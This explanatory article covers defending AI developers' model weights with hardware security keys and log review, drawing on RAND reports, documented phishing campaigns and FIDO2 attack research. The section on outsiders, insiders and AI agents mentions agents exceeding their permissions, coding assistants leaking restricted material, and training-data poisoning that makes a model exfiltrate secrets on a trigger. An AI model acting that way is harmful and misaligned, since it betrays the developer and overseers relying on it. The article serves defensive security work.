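# Hardware security keys and log review for protecting AI model infrastructure

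## What is at stake and how intruders get in

AI developers train models on large groups of computers and store the results as files. Staff log in to those computers and files over a network, so anyone who can log in as an engineer has that engineer's access. Two defences are hardware security keys and log review. A security key is a small physical device that holds private cryptographic keys and uses them to sign login requests without releasing them. A log is a time-stamped record of events, such as who read which file from which machine. In log review, a person examines these records, or software does and a person must act on its findings. Security keys make it harder to steal a login, and log review can reveal the use of a stolen one.

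### The systems and the file worth stealing

Staff at an AI developer work on laptops and sign in through an identity provider, the central service that gives them access to all other systems (single sign-on). Code repositories hold the software that trains and runs the models, and training clusters of thousands of linked processors execute it. Weight storage holds the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model.

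Model weights rarely stay in one place. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) lists five settings where a developer has to protect them: training, research, internal use, the public service, and installations that another organisation runs. Researchers may also make copies for their own experiments.

A thief who copies a model's weights avoids nearly all the cost of making the model. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. To run the stolen model, the thief needs processors, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal.

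A developer cannot recall a stolen model file the way it can cancel a stolen password within minutes. The thief can run the model on machines outside the developer's control and pass on more copies, all beyond the public service's usage monitoring and account bans. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

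The weights of leading models run to terabytes, which helps defenders somewhat because copying them takes time and produces traffic that somebody could notice. But RAND also points out that a compressed copy with only four bits per number can still perform decently, so a thief may need to move much less data than the original file size suggests.

### One intrusion, step by step

A credential is anything a system accepts as proof of identity, such as a password, a code, a cryptographic key or a token. Phishing uses a deceptive message or page to get someone to hand over a credential or run an attacker's program. Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof in addition to the password, often a code from a text message or an app. After a successful sign-in, the service issues a session token, which is data that lets the user make later requests without signing in again. Browsers usually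 store it as a cookie.

The victim in the following hypothetical intrusion is an engineer at an AI developer. The first steps copy a real campaign by TA419, a China-aligned espionage group whose methods the security company Proofpoint analysed. Help Net Security's *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (2026) describes the campaign.

The engineer receives an email from someone posing as a well-known figure in the field, who invites comments on a report. The email contains no link, so a mail filter has little to catch. Once the engineer replies, the sender emails a shortened link. A security key plays no part at this stage, but the mail system logs the sender and recipients, which will help if the company later needs to find out who else received the invitation.

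The link leads to a page imitating a folder on OneDrive, Microsoft's file-sharing service. Clicking on a document opens what looks like a separate browser window with a sign-in form, but the attackers have drawn it inside the page. TA419's software immediately forwards whatever the engineer types to Microsoft's real servers, so the password and the one-time code both work. The software also gives the attackers a live view, accepts the "Keep me signed in" prompt for them and is built to capture the session cookie at the end. This technique is called relay phishing, or adversary-in-the-middle phishing.

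A security key would stop this intrusion because its signature is valid only for the genuine site, so the attacker could not reuse anything captured by the fake page. Without a key, the identity provider's log shows a successful sign-in with both factors. A reviewer would have reason to doubt it only if they noticed a detail such as an unfamiliar network address.

The intruder uses the cookie to open the engineer's documents and code repositories from another machine. This involves no new sign-in, so a security key gives the engineer no further protection unless a system requires a fresh touch of the key. For sensitive actions, RAND recommends requiring a new authentication either every time or whenever a short period, such as 60 seconds, has passed since the last one. The repository logs record what the account opened and how much it downloaded.

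The intruder searches the code for credentials that programmers have left in it. This lapse is common, and RAND cites a finding that 5.5 of every 1,000 commits (saved changes) on GitHub, a widely used code-hosting service, contain an unprotected secret. One credential the intruder finds gives access to the training cluster. Programs use such credentials with no person present, so logging in does not require a security key. The cluster's log records a connection by a machine account, perhaps from a computer that has never used that account before.

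The intruder uses the cluster to read the weight files and send them out. The storage log shows which account read the files and when, and the network log shows a large outgoing transfer. Someone who sees these entries during the transfer can stop it, but a week later the entries can only help the company establish what it has lost.

The middle of this path closely resembles a 2022 attack outside the AI industry. RAND recounts that an attacker tricked Uber staff into giving up credentials and also used deception to get past an authentication app. The attacker then used those credentials to enter Uber's portal for SentinelOne, a security product, and ran code on more machines from there.

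### Known phishing attempts on AI company staff

The best documented attempt to hack an AI company's staff dates from May 2024. According to OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), a suspected China-based group called SweetSpecter emailed some OpenAI employees at both their work and personal addresses. The sender posed as a ChatGPT user with a technical problem and attached an archive called "some problems.zip". Opening the file inside would have displayed a document listing error messages while installing SugarGh0st RAT in the background. This program lets an attacker run commands on the machine, take screenshots and send data out.

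OpenAI learned of the campaign from an outside tip. It contacted the targeted employees and found that its existing controls had kept the emails out of their corporate inboxes. In May, Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024) had described what looks like the same campaign. Proofpoint had found fewer than ten targets, all with ties to one leading American AI organisation that it did not name.

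Security keys would have done little against this attack because it targeted the employee's machine, not the sign-in. An intruder who controls a laptop can use the sessions its owner has already opened. Detection then depends on someone noticing odd behaviour by the machine or account.

More recent campaigns rely on sign-in pages, but their known targets are people close to AI companies rather than inside them. In February 2026, TA419 posed as a senior Anthropic employee seeking a think-tank analyst's comments on military uses of Claude, Anthropic's model. In July 2026, it impersonated a former White House science official and an economist to reach AI policy experts. ITPro's *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials* dates the group's wider phishing activity to at least April 2025. It also reports Proofpoint's advice that likely targets consider phishing-resistant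 sign-in such as passkeys, which work only on the genuine site.

TechRadar's *Hackers use fake OpenAI, SpaceX, and Anthropic event invites* describes another campaign, with a wider range of targets, that used web pages for invented events to offer free AI subscriptions to visitors who signed in with a Microsoft or Google account. For Google accounts, the attackers used a relay much like TA419's. For Microsoft accounts, the victim first typed a code from the attackers into Microsoft's genuine device sign-in page, and Microsoft then issued a token to the attackers' session. That first exchange needs no fake sign-in page, so a defence that only defeats fake pages may not stop it.

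The public record is thin, and the one detailed case inside an AI company is more than two years old. That is little comfort, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public.

### Outsiders, insiders and AI agents

The hypothetical intruder above is an outsider with a stolen credential, the case that security keys address best. An insider with valid access, by contrast, signs in to the genuine site with their own key, as the rules require, so nothing about the sign-in is wrong. The evidence of wrongdoing is in what the person does afterwards, for example when an engineer reads the weights of a model unrelated to their work.

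RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. Recruiting an insider may be easier than people assume, because a foreign intelligence service can use a false identity and tailor its story to the employee's convictions. Warning signs can come from people as well as logs. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report which found that, in almost 40 percent of cases where employees were convicted of taking data out of their organisations, people around them had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

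The third possibility is an AI agent, a program built on an AI model that runs commands and opens files with little supervision. An agent works with credentials that staff have given it, so it can exceed its permission without stealing anything, and usually nobody is present to touch a security key. In a later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn that internal coding assistants with broad access might show restricted material to staff who are not allowed to see it, and that an attacker might poison a model's training data so that the model sends out secrets when a trigger appears. A reviewer can spot either problem only if the log separates the agent's actions from those of the employee whose account it uses.

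### RAND's attacker capacities and security levels

How much protection a developer needs depends on who is attacking. RAND's 2024 framework, which draws on interviews with 32 experts, lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at model weights, in nine categories. Only one category, with four vectors, concerns the theft or misuse of existing credentials. The other categories include software flaws, tampered equipment, bribery and military takeover. RAND stresses that strength against one category does not make up for weakness in another, so a developer with perfect sign-in security would still have to defend against most of the vectors. Logs cover more of them, because an intruder who comes in through a software flaw also has to read files and move data, which logs can record.

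RAND then sorts attackers into five operational capacities by the people, time and money they have, and defines five security levels to match. A system at level 3, for instance, can likely withstand attackers of capacity 3. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers | Rough upper size of one operation | Sign-in and logging measures that enter here |
|---|---|---|---|
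| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Ordinary multi-factor authentication; a log of which account accessed the weights and when |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Hardware security keys for sensitive interactions; a log of all such interactions that accepts new entries but no edits |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; insiders have fewer resources but significant access | Continuing manual monitoring of samples; automated anomaly detection |
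| 4 | Leading state institutions, standard operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Time-buffered review; hardware protection for logs; alerts on any behaviour outside known patterns |
| 5 | The most capable states, top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | No new measure of either kind in RAND's overview, which centres on near-total isolation of the weights |

"Sensitive interactions" here covers direct access to the weights, any code that can access them, and any code or configuration file that affects the system's security. Level 4 includes time-buffered review, which is a compulsory delay before changes to the code that controls access to the weights take effect.

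Level 1 looks weak against phishing, even by RAND's own figures. RAND mentions a phishing service that defeats multi-factor authentication for $400 a month, which is within an amateur attacker's $1,000 budget. RAND doesn't include security keys until level 2.

There is a similar gap between keeping logs and reading them. At level 1 the security team audits the logs after a breach, and at level 2 it has a full record that it can review. RAND does not call for people to routinely monitor sensitive interactions until level 3. A developer could therefore satisfy the logging parts of level 2 with a full log that nobody reads until something goes wrong. RAND also does not claim that level 2 covers insiders, though it calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

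RAND presents the levels as benchmarks, not as a certification standard. Its experts largely agreed on levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought level 3 was enough against every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND itself judged level 5 unattainable in 2024.

### Research secrets in ordinary accounts

The 2024 framework covers weights, which a developer can at least keep in a few guarded places. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend it to what they call algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. These insights are valuable even without the weights. Between 2012 and 2023, improved methods halved the computing power that language models needed for a given performance about every eight months. A thief without processors, data and skilled engineers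 can't use a stolen insight immediately, as they could a stolen weight file. But a thief who has those resources, or a buyer who does, can apply the insight to one new model after another.

Such insights are in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some take only a few sentences to explain. They lack the protection that weights get from their size, because a secret that fits in an email doesn't create an unusual transfer for anyone to notice. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts considered social engineering and the use of exposed credentials feasible even for amateurs. Security keys and logs can't stop a researcher from talking too freely at a conference, but they can protect the mail, document and chat accounts where much of the same knowledge is written down, including accounts whose owners have no access to a training cluster. If a developer issues keys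 only to the few people who can reach the weights, all those other accounts remain vulnerable to the relay page described above.

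## Choosing a sign-in method that a fake page cannot defeat

A relay page can defeat most of the common sign-in methods, and many companies still use the weakest of them. Help Net Security's *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords* reports a survey of 1,890 technology and security professionals in nine countries. The most common way to sign in to work was a username and password, at 43 percent, although 87 percent of respondents said they were familiar with passkeys. Yubico, which makes security keys, and Okta, which sells identity-provider software, ran the survey and stand to gain from this result.

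Survey respondents also compared two emails from a personnel department, one written by a person and one by an AI system. Only 36 percent correctly identified the human one. This suggests that an email's wording gives even a careful reader little evidence to judge it by, although the task didn't test whether respondents could spot phishing.

A developer therefore needs a sign-in method that works even when an employee is fooled. *Digital Identity Guidelines*, by Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, sets out the sign-in rules that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in July 2025. Its chapter *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* defines phishing resistance as a sign-in protocol's ability to keep secrets and valid proofs from an impostor without relying on the user's vigilance.

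### One relay attack against five methods

Suppose an AI developer's staff sign in at login.example.com. An attacker registers login-example.com and puts a copy of the sign-in page there. An engineer types a username and password into the copy, and the attacker's software enters them at the real site within seconds. Whether the attacker then gets in depends on the sign-in method.

| Method | Next step | Result |
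|---|---|---|
| Password alone | None | Fails at once. The attacker is in, and can return until someone changes the password |
| Text-message code | The genuine site texts a code to the engineer, who types it into the fake page | Fails when the software forwards the code |
| Authenticator-app code | The engineer reads the current code from the app and types it into the fake page | Fails when the software forwards the code before it expires |
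| Push approval | The genuine site sends a prompt to the engineer's phone, and the engineer approves it | Fails at the approval, which lets in the attacker's session |
| Security key | The fake page asks the browser for a signature | Holds, because the browser blocks the request or the key has no credential for the fake domain |

Sign-in codes don't stop a relay, even though they expire quickly and work only once. NIST allows up to ten minutes for a text-message sign-in and requires clock-based app codes to change at least every two minutes, which is ample time for software that forwards a code immediately. The single-use rule stops someone from reusing a code that the engineer has already used, but in a relay the attacker uses it first. NIST attributes the weakness to manual entry, because a code that a person types isn't tied to the particular session it unlocks.

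An attacker can also receive text-message codes by persuading a mobile carrier to move the engineer's number to another phone. Codes sent over the telephone network are the only method that NIST currently labels "restricted", so an organisation using them must accept the risk, offer an alternative and plan for their withdrawal. App codes avoid the carrier, but the server has to hold a copy of the secret that generates them, and a thief who breaks into that server could compute everyone's codes.

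With push approvals, an attacker who has the password may not need a fake page. They can send repeated prompts until the engineer approves one to make them stop. For this reason, NIST no longer accepts prompts that only ask the user to compare two numbers and tap. The user has to transfer a number from one device to the other. This makes a careless approval less likely, but an attacker can still relay the sign-in through a fake page. The page displays the number that the genuine site has just shown the attacker, and the engineer types it into the phone.

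### Registering a key and signing in

Security keys follow two standards, together called FIDO2. WebAuthn governs the exchange between website and browser, and the Client to Authenticator Protocol governs the exchange between browser and key. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, first issued WebAuthn in March 2019. The current version, Level 3, dates from 25 August 2026, according to PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains*.

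The account below follows that version, W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026). Every credential belongs to one site identifier, which is a domain name such as example.com. Registration creates the credential:

1. The engineer opens the genuine page, having signed in by other means or while creating the account. The server sends the browser a random challenge, the site identifier, an account identifier and a list of signature algorithms it accepts.
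2. The browser checks that the page's own domain entitles it to use this site identifier, then passes the request to the security key.
3. The engineer touches the key. The key generates a new pair of cryptographic keys for this site and account: a private key that makes signatures and a public key that can only check them.
4. The security key returns the public key with a credential ID, which works as a label. The server stores both with the engineer's account.

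The private key never leaves the device unencrypted, and not even the owner can read it. Some devices have no room to store a private key for each site, so they encrypt each key with a secret built into the device and use the result as the credential ID. The server stores this ID but cannot decrypt it. A thief who breaks into the server gets public keys and credential IDs, which are not enough to sign in.

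Later sign-ins use the same pair:

1. The server sends a new random challenge. W3C's sample code uses 32 random bytes, and NIST requires at least eight.
2. The browser compares the site identifier in the request with the domain of the page. The two must be equal, or the identifier must be a parent of the page's domain. A page at login.example.com may ask for login.example.com or example.com, but not for m.login.example.com or com. If the check fails, the browser returns a "SecurityError" and sends nothing to the key.
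3. The browser writes a short text called clientDataJSON, which contains the challenge and the page's origin (its protocol, domain and port). It computes the SHA-256 hash of this text, a 32-byte fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character, and sends the hash to the key with the site identifier.
4. The key looks for a credential with exactly this site identifier. If it finds one, it waits for a touch, raises its signature counter and assembles a second structure called authenticatorData. It then signs the two together.
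5. The browser returns the signature, both structures and the credential ID to the server.

The signature has this form:

signature = Sign(private key, authenticatorData ‖ SHA-256(clientDataJSON))

The symbol ‖ means that the key joins the two byte strings end to end. In an ordinary sign-in, authenticatorData is 37 bytes and the hash is 32, so the key signs 69 bytes. Each field is there to stop a particular kind of abuse.

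| Structure | Field | Content | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| authenticatorData, from the key | Site identifier hash | SHA-256 of the site identifier (32 bytes) | A signature made for another site |
| | Flags | Whether the user touched the key, whether they also gave a PIN or fingerprint, and whether the credential can leave the device (1 byte) | Signing with nobody present |
| | Counter | A number that rises with each signature (4 bytes) | Unnoticed use of a cloned key |
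| clientDataJSON, from the browser | Type | "webauthn.get" for a sign-in | A registration signature passed off as a sign-in |
| | Challenge | The server's random bytes | Replay of an old signature |
| | Origin | The protocol, domain and port of the page | A relay through a fake page |

When the server receives the reply, it uses the credential ID to find the stored public key and verifies the signature. It also checks that the type, challenge, origin and site identifier hash match the values it expects, and that the flags meet its own policy. According to W3C, the standard's full benefits depend on the server performing these checks, so a developer that runs its own sign-in server and skips the origin check loses one defence.

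The counter gives a weaker signal than the other fields. If the new value is not higher than the stored one, somebody may have cloned the key, but a malfunction or a server that processes two sign-ins out of order can produce the same result. The counter also doesn't show which of two devices is the copy. Some authenticators (W3C's term for anything that holds these credentials, in hardware or software) always report zero, so their counters give no warning of cloning.

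Touching the key shows that someone is present, but not who. To verify who it is, the server can require the key to ask for a PIN or fingerprint, which the key checks locally and never sends to the site. NIST then counts the key as two factors. NIST also requires PINs to have at least four characters and the key to lock after at most ten wrong attempts in a row, so a thief gets few guesses. An attacker who collects the PIN through a phishing page gains little, because the PIN is useless without the key.

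### The genuine domain and the look-alike

Suppose the engineer registered the key with the site identifier example.com. When login.example.com requests a sign-in, the browser allows it because example.com is a parent of the page's domain. The key finds the matching credential and signs. The server checks that the response contains its own challenge, the origin login.example.com and the hash of example.com, then lets the engineer in.

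Now the engineer lands on login-example.com. The relay software has already started a sign-in at the genuine site and received a valid challenge, so it only needs a signature, which it can try to get in a few ways.

If a fake page at login-example.com asks for the credential of example.com, the browser refuses and never passes the request to the key, because login-example.com is neither example.com nor a subdomain of it. Browsers compare the whole parts between the dots, so it doesn't matter that the fake address ends in the letters "example.com", which may mislead a hurried reader.

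The page can also ask for a credential under its own name. The browser permits this because any site may use its own domain, but the key was never registered with login-example.com and has no credential to sign with. If the attacker first persuades the engineer to register there, the key creates a new pair for the fake site. Its signature then fails at the real server, which doesn't have the matching public key. The origin and the site identifier hash would also be wrong.

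Editing the reply on its way to the server doesn't work either. If the attacker changes the origin in clientDataJSON to the genuine one, the hash changes and the signature no longer matches. The attacker can't make a new signature without the private key. This protection works even if the engineer doesn't notice anything wrong.

Any page allowed to use the site identifier can request a credential registered under it. If the identifier is example.com, an intruder who took over a forgotten demonstration site at old.example.com could request the engineer's credential and pass the browser's check. A server that accepts only login.example.com as an origin would still reject the sign-in attempt. The developer could also register keys under the narrower identifier login.example.com, but other subdomains would then need their own credentials.

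Level 3 of the standard adds another exception. A company with several domains can publish a list of them on its main one, and supporting browsers let pages on the listed domains use the same credential. Those browsers must accept at least five different names on the list. An intruder who could edit the list could add a look-alike domain, so the list needs the same protection as the sign-in page.

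All these checks depend on the browser correctly identifying the site it has reached. NIST calls this approach verifier name binding and accepts it as phishing-resistant, but considers another design, channel binding, more secure. Channel binding ties the proof to the particular encrypted connection, so an impostor cannot use the proof even with a certificate (the file by which a site proves its name to browsers) for the genuine domain. US government smart cards use channel binding.

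### Device-bound and synced passkeys

A passkey is a sign-in credential built on FIDO2. Laptops, phones and password managers can hold passkeys, as can separate security keys. A device-bound passkey cannot leave the device that created it, while a synced passkey can spread to the owner's other devices through a cloud account. The relay page fails against both types because both go through the checks above, but they differ in who else might get the private key.

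NIST's *Syncable Authenticators*, an appendix to the 2025 guideline, accepts synced passkeys at the middle of its three assurance levels but not at the highest. The highest level requires private keys that software cannot export, and syncing a passkey exports its private key. A separate security key or a protected chip inside a laptop can meet this requirement.

The argument for device-bound passkeys is that syncing gives attackers new ways in. An attacker who takes over the cloud account, or tricks its provider into granting account recovery, may be able to load the passkey onto their own machine. They could use a relay page to phish the cloud account that protects the passkey. The cloud store is also a target, which is why NIST wants it to hold only encrypted key material. Some services also let users share passkeys with other people. An employer can see little of this if the passkey is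 in an employee's personal account.

There is also a good case for synced passkeys. An engineer who loses a phone still has the credential on a laptop and doesn't need the help desk. Nobody has to buy, post or replace hardware keys. NIST notes that people who want to share access can share any kind of credential, including passwords and codes. It also warns that strict hardware rules for services open to the public would probably push users towards methods that are vulnerable to phishing. Companies can reduce the risks of syncing by managing the devices and accounts that a passkey can sync to.

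W3C's examples show much the same split. The consumer example uses a synced passkey, while in the workforce example the employer mails the employee a preconfigured security key and sends a temporary PIN separately.

An AI developer has stronger reasons than most to pay for device-bound keys, since RAND's level 2 already calls for hardware keys for anyone who touches the weights or the code around them. Administrators of the identity provider need them just as much, because they can change how everyone else signs in. For an account that has neither kind of access and would otherwise rely on text messages, a managed synced passkey is a large improvement, and waiting for hardware would be a mistake.

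The server can tell synced passkeys from device-bound ones using two flags in authenticatorData. The backup eligibility flag shows whether the credential can ever leave its device, and it never changes. The backup state flag shows whether a copy currently exists. A developer that wants only device-bound passkeys can reject any registration with the eligibility flag set. But the authenticator sets these flags itself, so malicious software could set them to any value.

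### Attestation

Attestation lets the server check what kind of device is being registered. When a security key registers, it can sign the new public key with a separate attestation key from its manufacturer and send a certificate for the attestation key. The server checks the signature and certificate against manufacturers it trusts. The registration data also includes a 128-bit model identifier, which is the same for all substantially identical devices from one manufacturer. Without attestation, the server can't rely on this identifier, because any program can copy it.

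A developer can use attestation to accept only the security key models it has approved. If an engineer tries to register a password manager instead of the key from the IT department, the server rejects it. NIST recommends attestation for the US government's internal systems but doesn't recommend requiring it for public services, because many consumer products don't support it.

W3C lets browsers withhold a device's make and model by default to protect users' privacy, so the server has to request attestation or it will receive a blank. If the server keeps the original attestation data, it can verify the data again later, for example when a manufacturer reports a fault.

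Attestation identifies the model of a security key, not the person holding it. An intruder who already controls an account could buy an approved key and register it, and the attestation would be genuine. The rules for adding a key determine whether this works.

### Field evidence from Google, Cloudflare and Twilio

The best public test of the relay attack against security keys took place on 20 July 2022 at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company (Cloudflare, 2022). Somebody registered a domain that combined Cloudflare's name with that of Okta, its identity provider. Less than 40 minutes later, at least 76 employees received text messages linking to a copy of the Okta sign-in page. The messages reached their work and personal phones within a minute. Some of their relatives received messages too.

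The page sent whatever people typed to the attacker through Telegram, a messaging service, and then asked for a one-time code. Three employees, about one in 25 of the known recipients, entered their usernames and passwords. Krebs on Security (2022) also reported, based on the intercepted credentials, that at least three Cloudflare employees had fallen for the message.

Cloudflare requires a security key for every application and doesn't use one-time codes, so the three employees had no code to give away. Its logs show that the attacker tried to sign in with the correct passwords and failed each time at the key. Staff had begun reporting the messages almost immediately, and the hosting company took the page down 36 minutes after the first reports. Cloudflare reset the three passwords 11 minutes later. Without the keys, the attacker would still have had more than half an hour to sign in.

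A very similar attack targeted Twilio, a communications company, at about the same time. *A Tale of Two Phishes* (2022), from the security vendor Zimperium, recounts that attackers stole credentials from several employees by text message and used them to enter internal data systems. Zimperium attributes both attacks to the same group, while Cloudflare says only that information from the attacker's server indicated Twilio was among the targets.

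Cloudflare's own logs are stronger evidence than the comparison with Twilio. They show sign-in attempts with correct passwords failing at the key requirement, which is the step where the protocol should stop a relay. The comparison is not a controlled experiment, because the two companies differed in staff, software and alertness. Cloudflare also sells some of the products it credits with the outcome.

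A security key does not address another part of the attack. After the victim entered the code, the page was built to download AnyDesk, a program that would have given the attacker remote control of the machine. None of Cloudflare's employees got that far, and the company says its security software would have blocked the installation.

Google's experience covers a longer period. Cloudflare wrote in 2022 that, like Google, it had seen no successful phishing since it gave its staff security keys. Both companies could report only what their security teams noticed, so some thefts may have gone undetected. But if staff had kept losing accounts to fake pages, the companies would probably have noticed some of the losses.

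Google also compared login challenges in a 2019 study, with separate results for automated bots, bulk phishing and targeted phishing. The distinction matters to an AI developer because the attackers described in the previous section, who study an engineer and write to them personally, belong in the targeted group. A bot that tries leaked passwords will fail against almost any second proof, so a good result against bots is not a reason to choose one method over another. Cloudflare's *The (hard) key to stop phishing* (2022) cites Google research on account takeovers to rank hardware keys among the most secure sign-in methods.

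This field evidence is at least four years old, but the relay technique has changed little since. In 2026, TA419's software automates much of what the 2022 attackers seem to have done by hand, and forwarding faster doesn't help attackers if the browser refuses the request. The older cases can't show how well security keys protect against attackers who stop relying on the fake page and target the laptop or the key itself.

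### Attacks on FIDO2 and on the keys themselves

In *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication*, Berladskyy and Aßmuth (2026) built two attacks in the laboratory. Both succeeded, but both began with a victim's computer that the attacker had already tampered with.

The first of them, "authenticator deception", causes the browser to treat the attacker's server as the real site. The victim had a Windows 10 machine and a passkey for the web service Linear, stored in the password manager Bitwarden. The researchers set the victim's Firefox browser to trust their own certificate authority, an issuer of website certificates. From the same local network, they then redirected traffic for Linear's domain to their own server. Firefox gave no warning because the domain was correct and the certificate came from an authority it trusted.

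Meanwhile, the researchers started a sign-in at the real Linear with their own account and copied the challenge to the fake page. The victim approved the request. The researchers put the resulting signature and the victim's user ID into their own unfinished sign-in, and Linear let them in as the victim. The relay worked this time because the domain name was correct everywhere, from the browser's check to the signed data. This kind of weakness leads NIST to rate channel binding higher.

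Berladskyy and Aßmuth carried out every step by hand. The attacker must also be on the victim's network, and the attack fails if the router or the computer protects against such redirection. They didn't try it with a hardware key. But the attack doesn't seem to depend on Bitwarden, and a security key would probably also sign if a deceived browser gave it the correct site identifier.

Researchers demonstrated the "infected authenticator" attack on a Google account by changing the source code of KeePassXC, a password manager that stores passkeys on the user's own computer. Each time the victim registered a passkey, the altered program used a key pair that the attackers already knew. This method does not work on a hardware key, which generates the pair inside the device. A company that requires attestation from approved hardware would also reject the altered program at registration.

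These experiments prove the attacks are possible, but they can't show how often they would succeed or whether anyone uses them. Berladskyy and Aßmuth conclude that the claim of phishing resistance largely holds. All the attacks on FIDO2 they examined required either a compromised machine or physical closeness to the victim.

Their review of earlier work does include attacks on hardware keys. In a 2024 attack by Mahdad and colleagues, malware opens a hidden browser window and signs in to the genuine site there, while a visible page prompts the victim to touch the key. Most security keys have no screen, so the victim can't see which request the touch approves. A 2025 attack by Kim and colleagues needs no malware on the victim's machine, but the attacker has to be within Bluetooth range when the victim signs in by scanning a code with a phone.

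A security key can also leak the secret it holds. EUCLEAK, a flaw made public in 2024, allows a side-channel attack, which recovers a secret from physical traces of a calculation, such as the electromagnetic radiation a chip gives off while it signs. The attacker needs physical possession of the key, which rules out a remote phishing group but not an intelligence service with access to a hotel room or a colleague who borrows a key from a desk.

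Several measures already described limit the damage. If the attacker returns the key and both it and the copy remain in use, their counters will eventually conflict. Attestation records tell the company which employees hold an affected model. NIST requires a way to cancel a key as soon as its owner reports it missing, but owners won't report a key that is returned before they notice it was gone. The practical risk is small for most staff and greater for the few whose keys give access to the weight storage.

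Few attackers would go to this trouble if an easier method worked. Berladskyy and Aßmuth describe an attack they class as easy, in which the fake page displays a false notice that passkeys are temporarily unavailable and prompts for the password instead. The attack bypasses the cryptography and works wherever the genuine site still accepts that password as a fallback.

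## Issuing keys and removing the weaker ways to sign in

A developer can give every engineer a security key and still lose an account to a relay page. This happens when the identity provider continues to accept a fallback method, a weaker way to sign in or recover an account that stays available beside the key. The attacker doesn't have to use the engineer's usual method and will choose the easiest one that the genuine site accepts:

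effort to take over an account = the lowest effort needed to defeat any one accepted method

An account that accepts alternative ways to sign in is only as secure as the weakest of them. Requiring a code as well as a password makes an attack harder, but if the account accepts a code in place of a security key, an attacker who can get the code doesn't need the key. Account recovery is also an alternative way in. If an engineer can reset a work account through a personal mailbox, anyone who takes over the mailbox can do the same.

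The Yubico and Okta survey from the previous section gives some idea of how many companies still rely on weak methods. Sataua's *‘The gap was not the awareness’* (2026), an article in Fortune, reports that Talker Research questioned the 1,890 professionals, all at companies with at least 500 employees, in July 2026. The sponsors published the results on 7 October. About 23 percent said their organisation did not require multi-factor authentication for every application and service. Those organisations may still require it for most of their systems, since a single exempt application would justify the answer, but one may be enough for an intruder to get in.

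According to Help Net Security, 52 percent of respondents received a username and password when they started their current job. The sponsors argue that companies should issue phishing-resistant credentials to new staff from the start, because people keep using whatever the IT department gives them on the first day.

The survey is much weaker evidence about attacks. Forty-four percent of respondents said that AI-driven phishing had succeeded at their organisation in the past year, and about as many said it had not. Respondents could only report what they believed, so a company that missed an intrusion would count as not having had one.

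### Fallback methods and planted passkeys

Abnormal AI's *iAuthFlow v2 Enrolls Google Passkeys That Survive Password Resets* (2026) describes a phishing kit that exploits both a fallback sign-in method and the process for adding a new passkey. The kit is on sale in a Russian-language crime forum and costs $10,000 before extras. In the seller's video, the target signs in to a Google test account through a fake page. Google offers the account's existing passkey as an option, but the target types a code from an authenticator app instead, and the kit passes the code on to Google.

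Six seconds after the sign-in, the kit had registered a second passkey that the attacker controlled, while the target looked at a fake page showing that verification was in progress. The target later changed the password. This ended the attacker's session but did not remove the passkey, because passwords and passkeys are separate credentials. The attacker then chose another way to sign in and used the planted passkey to get back into the mailbox.

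Abnormal AI, which sells email security, did not run the attack itself. It relied on posts and videos from the kit's seller, who had an incentive to make the kit look effective. Biometric Update's *Google passkey attack exposes credential enrollment weak spot* notes that Google may make users wait up to seven days before they can sign in with a new passkey. Google may also ask for further proof of identity before registering one. The video therefore doesn't establish how often the kit would work on real accounts. But the risk exists wherever an attacker can add a passkey using only a session that began with a phished code.

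To prevent fallback to weaker sign-in methods, the developer can set the identity provider to accept only security keys. The "Only security key" setting in Google Workspace, Google's office software for organisations, does this, although it also accepts passkeys. An administrator should then try to sign in to a test account with its old password and code. The sign-in log should show no successful sign-ins without a key.

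Stopping attackers from planting passkeys takes a separate check at registration. If the identity provider requires a fresh signature from an existing key before it adds another, a relay page can't supply that signature. Abnormal AI suggests that the kit may create its passkey in software, using a Chromium browser feature. An attestation requirement would block such a passkey.

After any suspected intrusion, the security team should compare the credentials on the account with the company's record of issued keys and delete any that don't match. Abnormal AI also recommends checking mail forwarding rules, recovery settings and the outside applications that can read the account. The team should finish this work before returning the account to its owner, because resetting the password and ending the sessions would not remove a passkey the intruder had added.

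### Deception by telephone

Attackers can also persuade an employee to help with the registration. Okta's *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment* (Bordjiba, 2026) analyses a phishing kit that one extortion group has used since April 2026. Its targets include technology, healthcare and aviation companies. A caller tells the employee to register a new passkey and directs them to a copy of Microsoft's pages. During the call, an operator changes the page to request whichever code or approval Microsoft has just required.

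The employee then completes a fake passkey registration. Bordjiba infers from the kit's code that the attackers probably use this time to register their own passkey in the real account. Okta had not directly observed the takeover of a Microsoft account.

The campaign also exposes a weakness in email notices. Microsoft emails the account owner whenever someone adds a passkey, but an employee who believes they have just added one will expect that email, and the attackers can give their passkey a harmless name. A developer should therefore send the same notice to its security team, who can check whether the company issued a key to that person.

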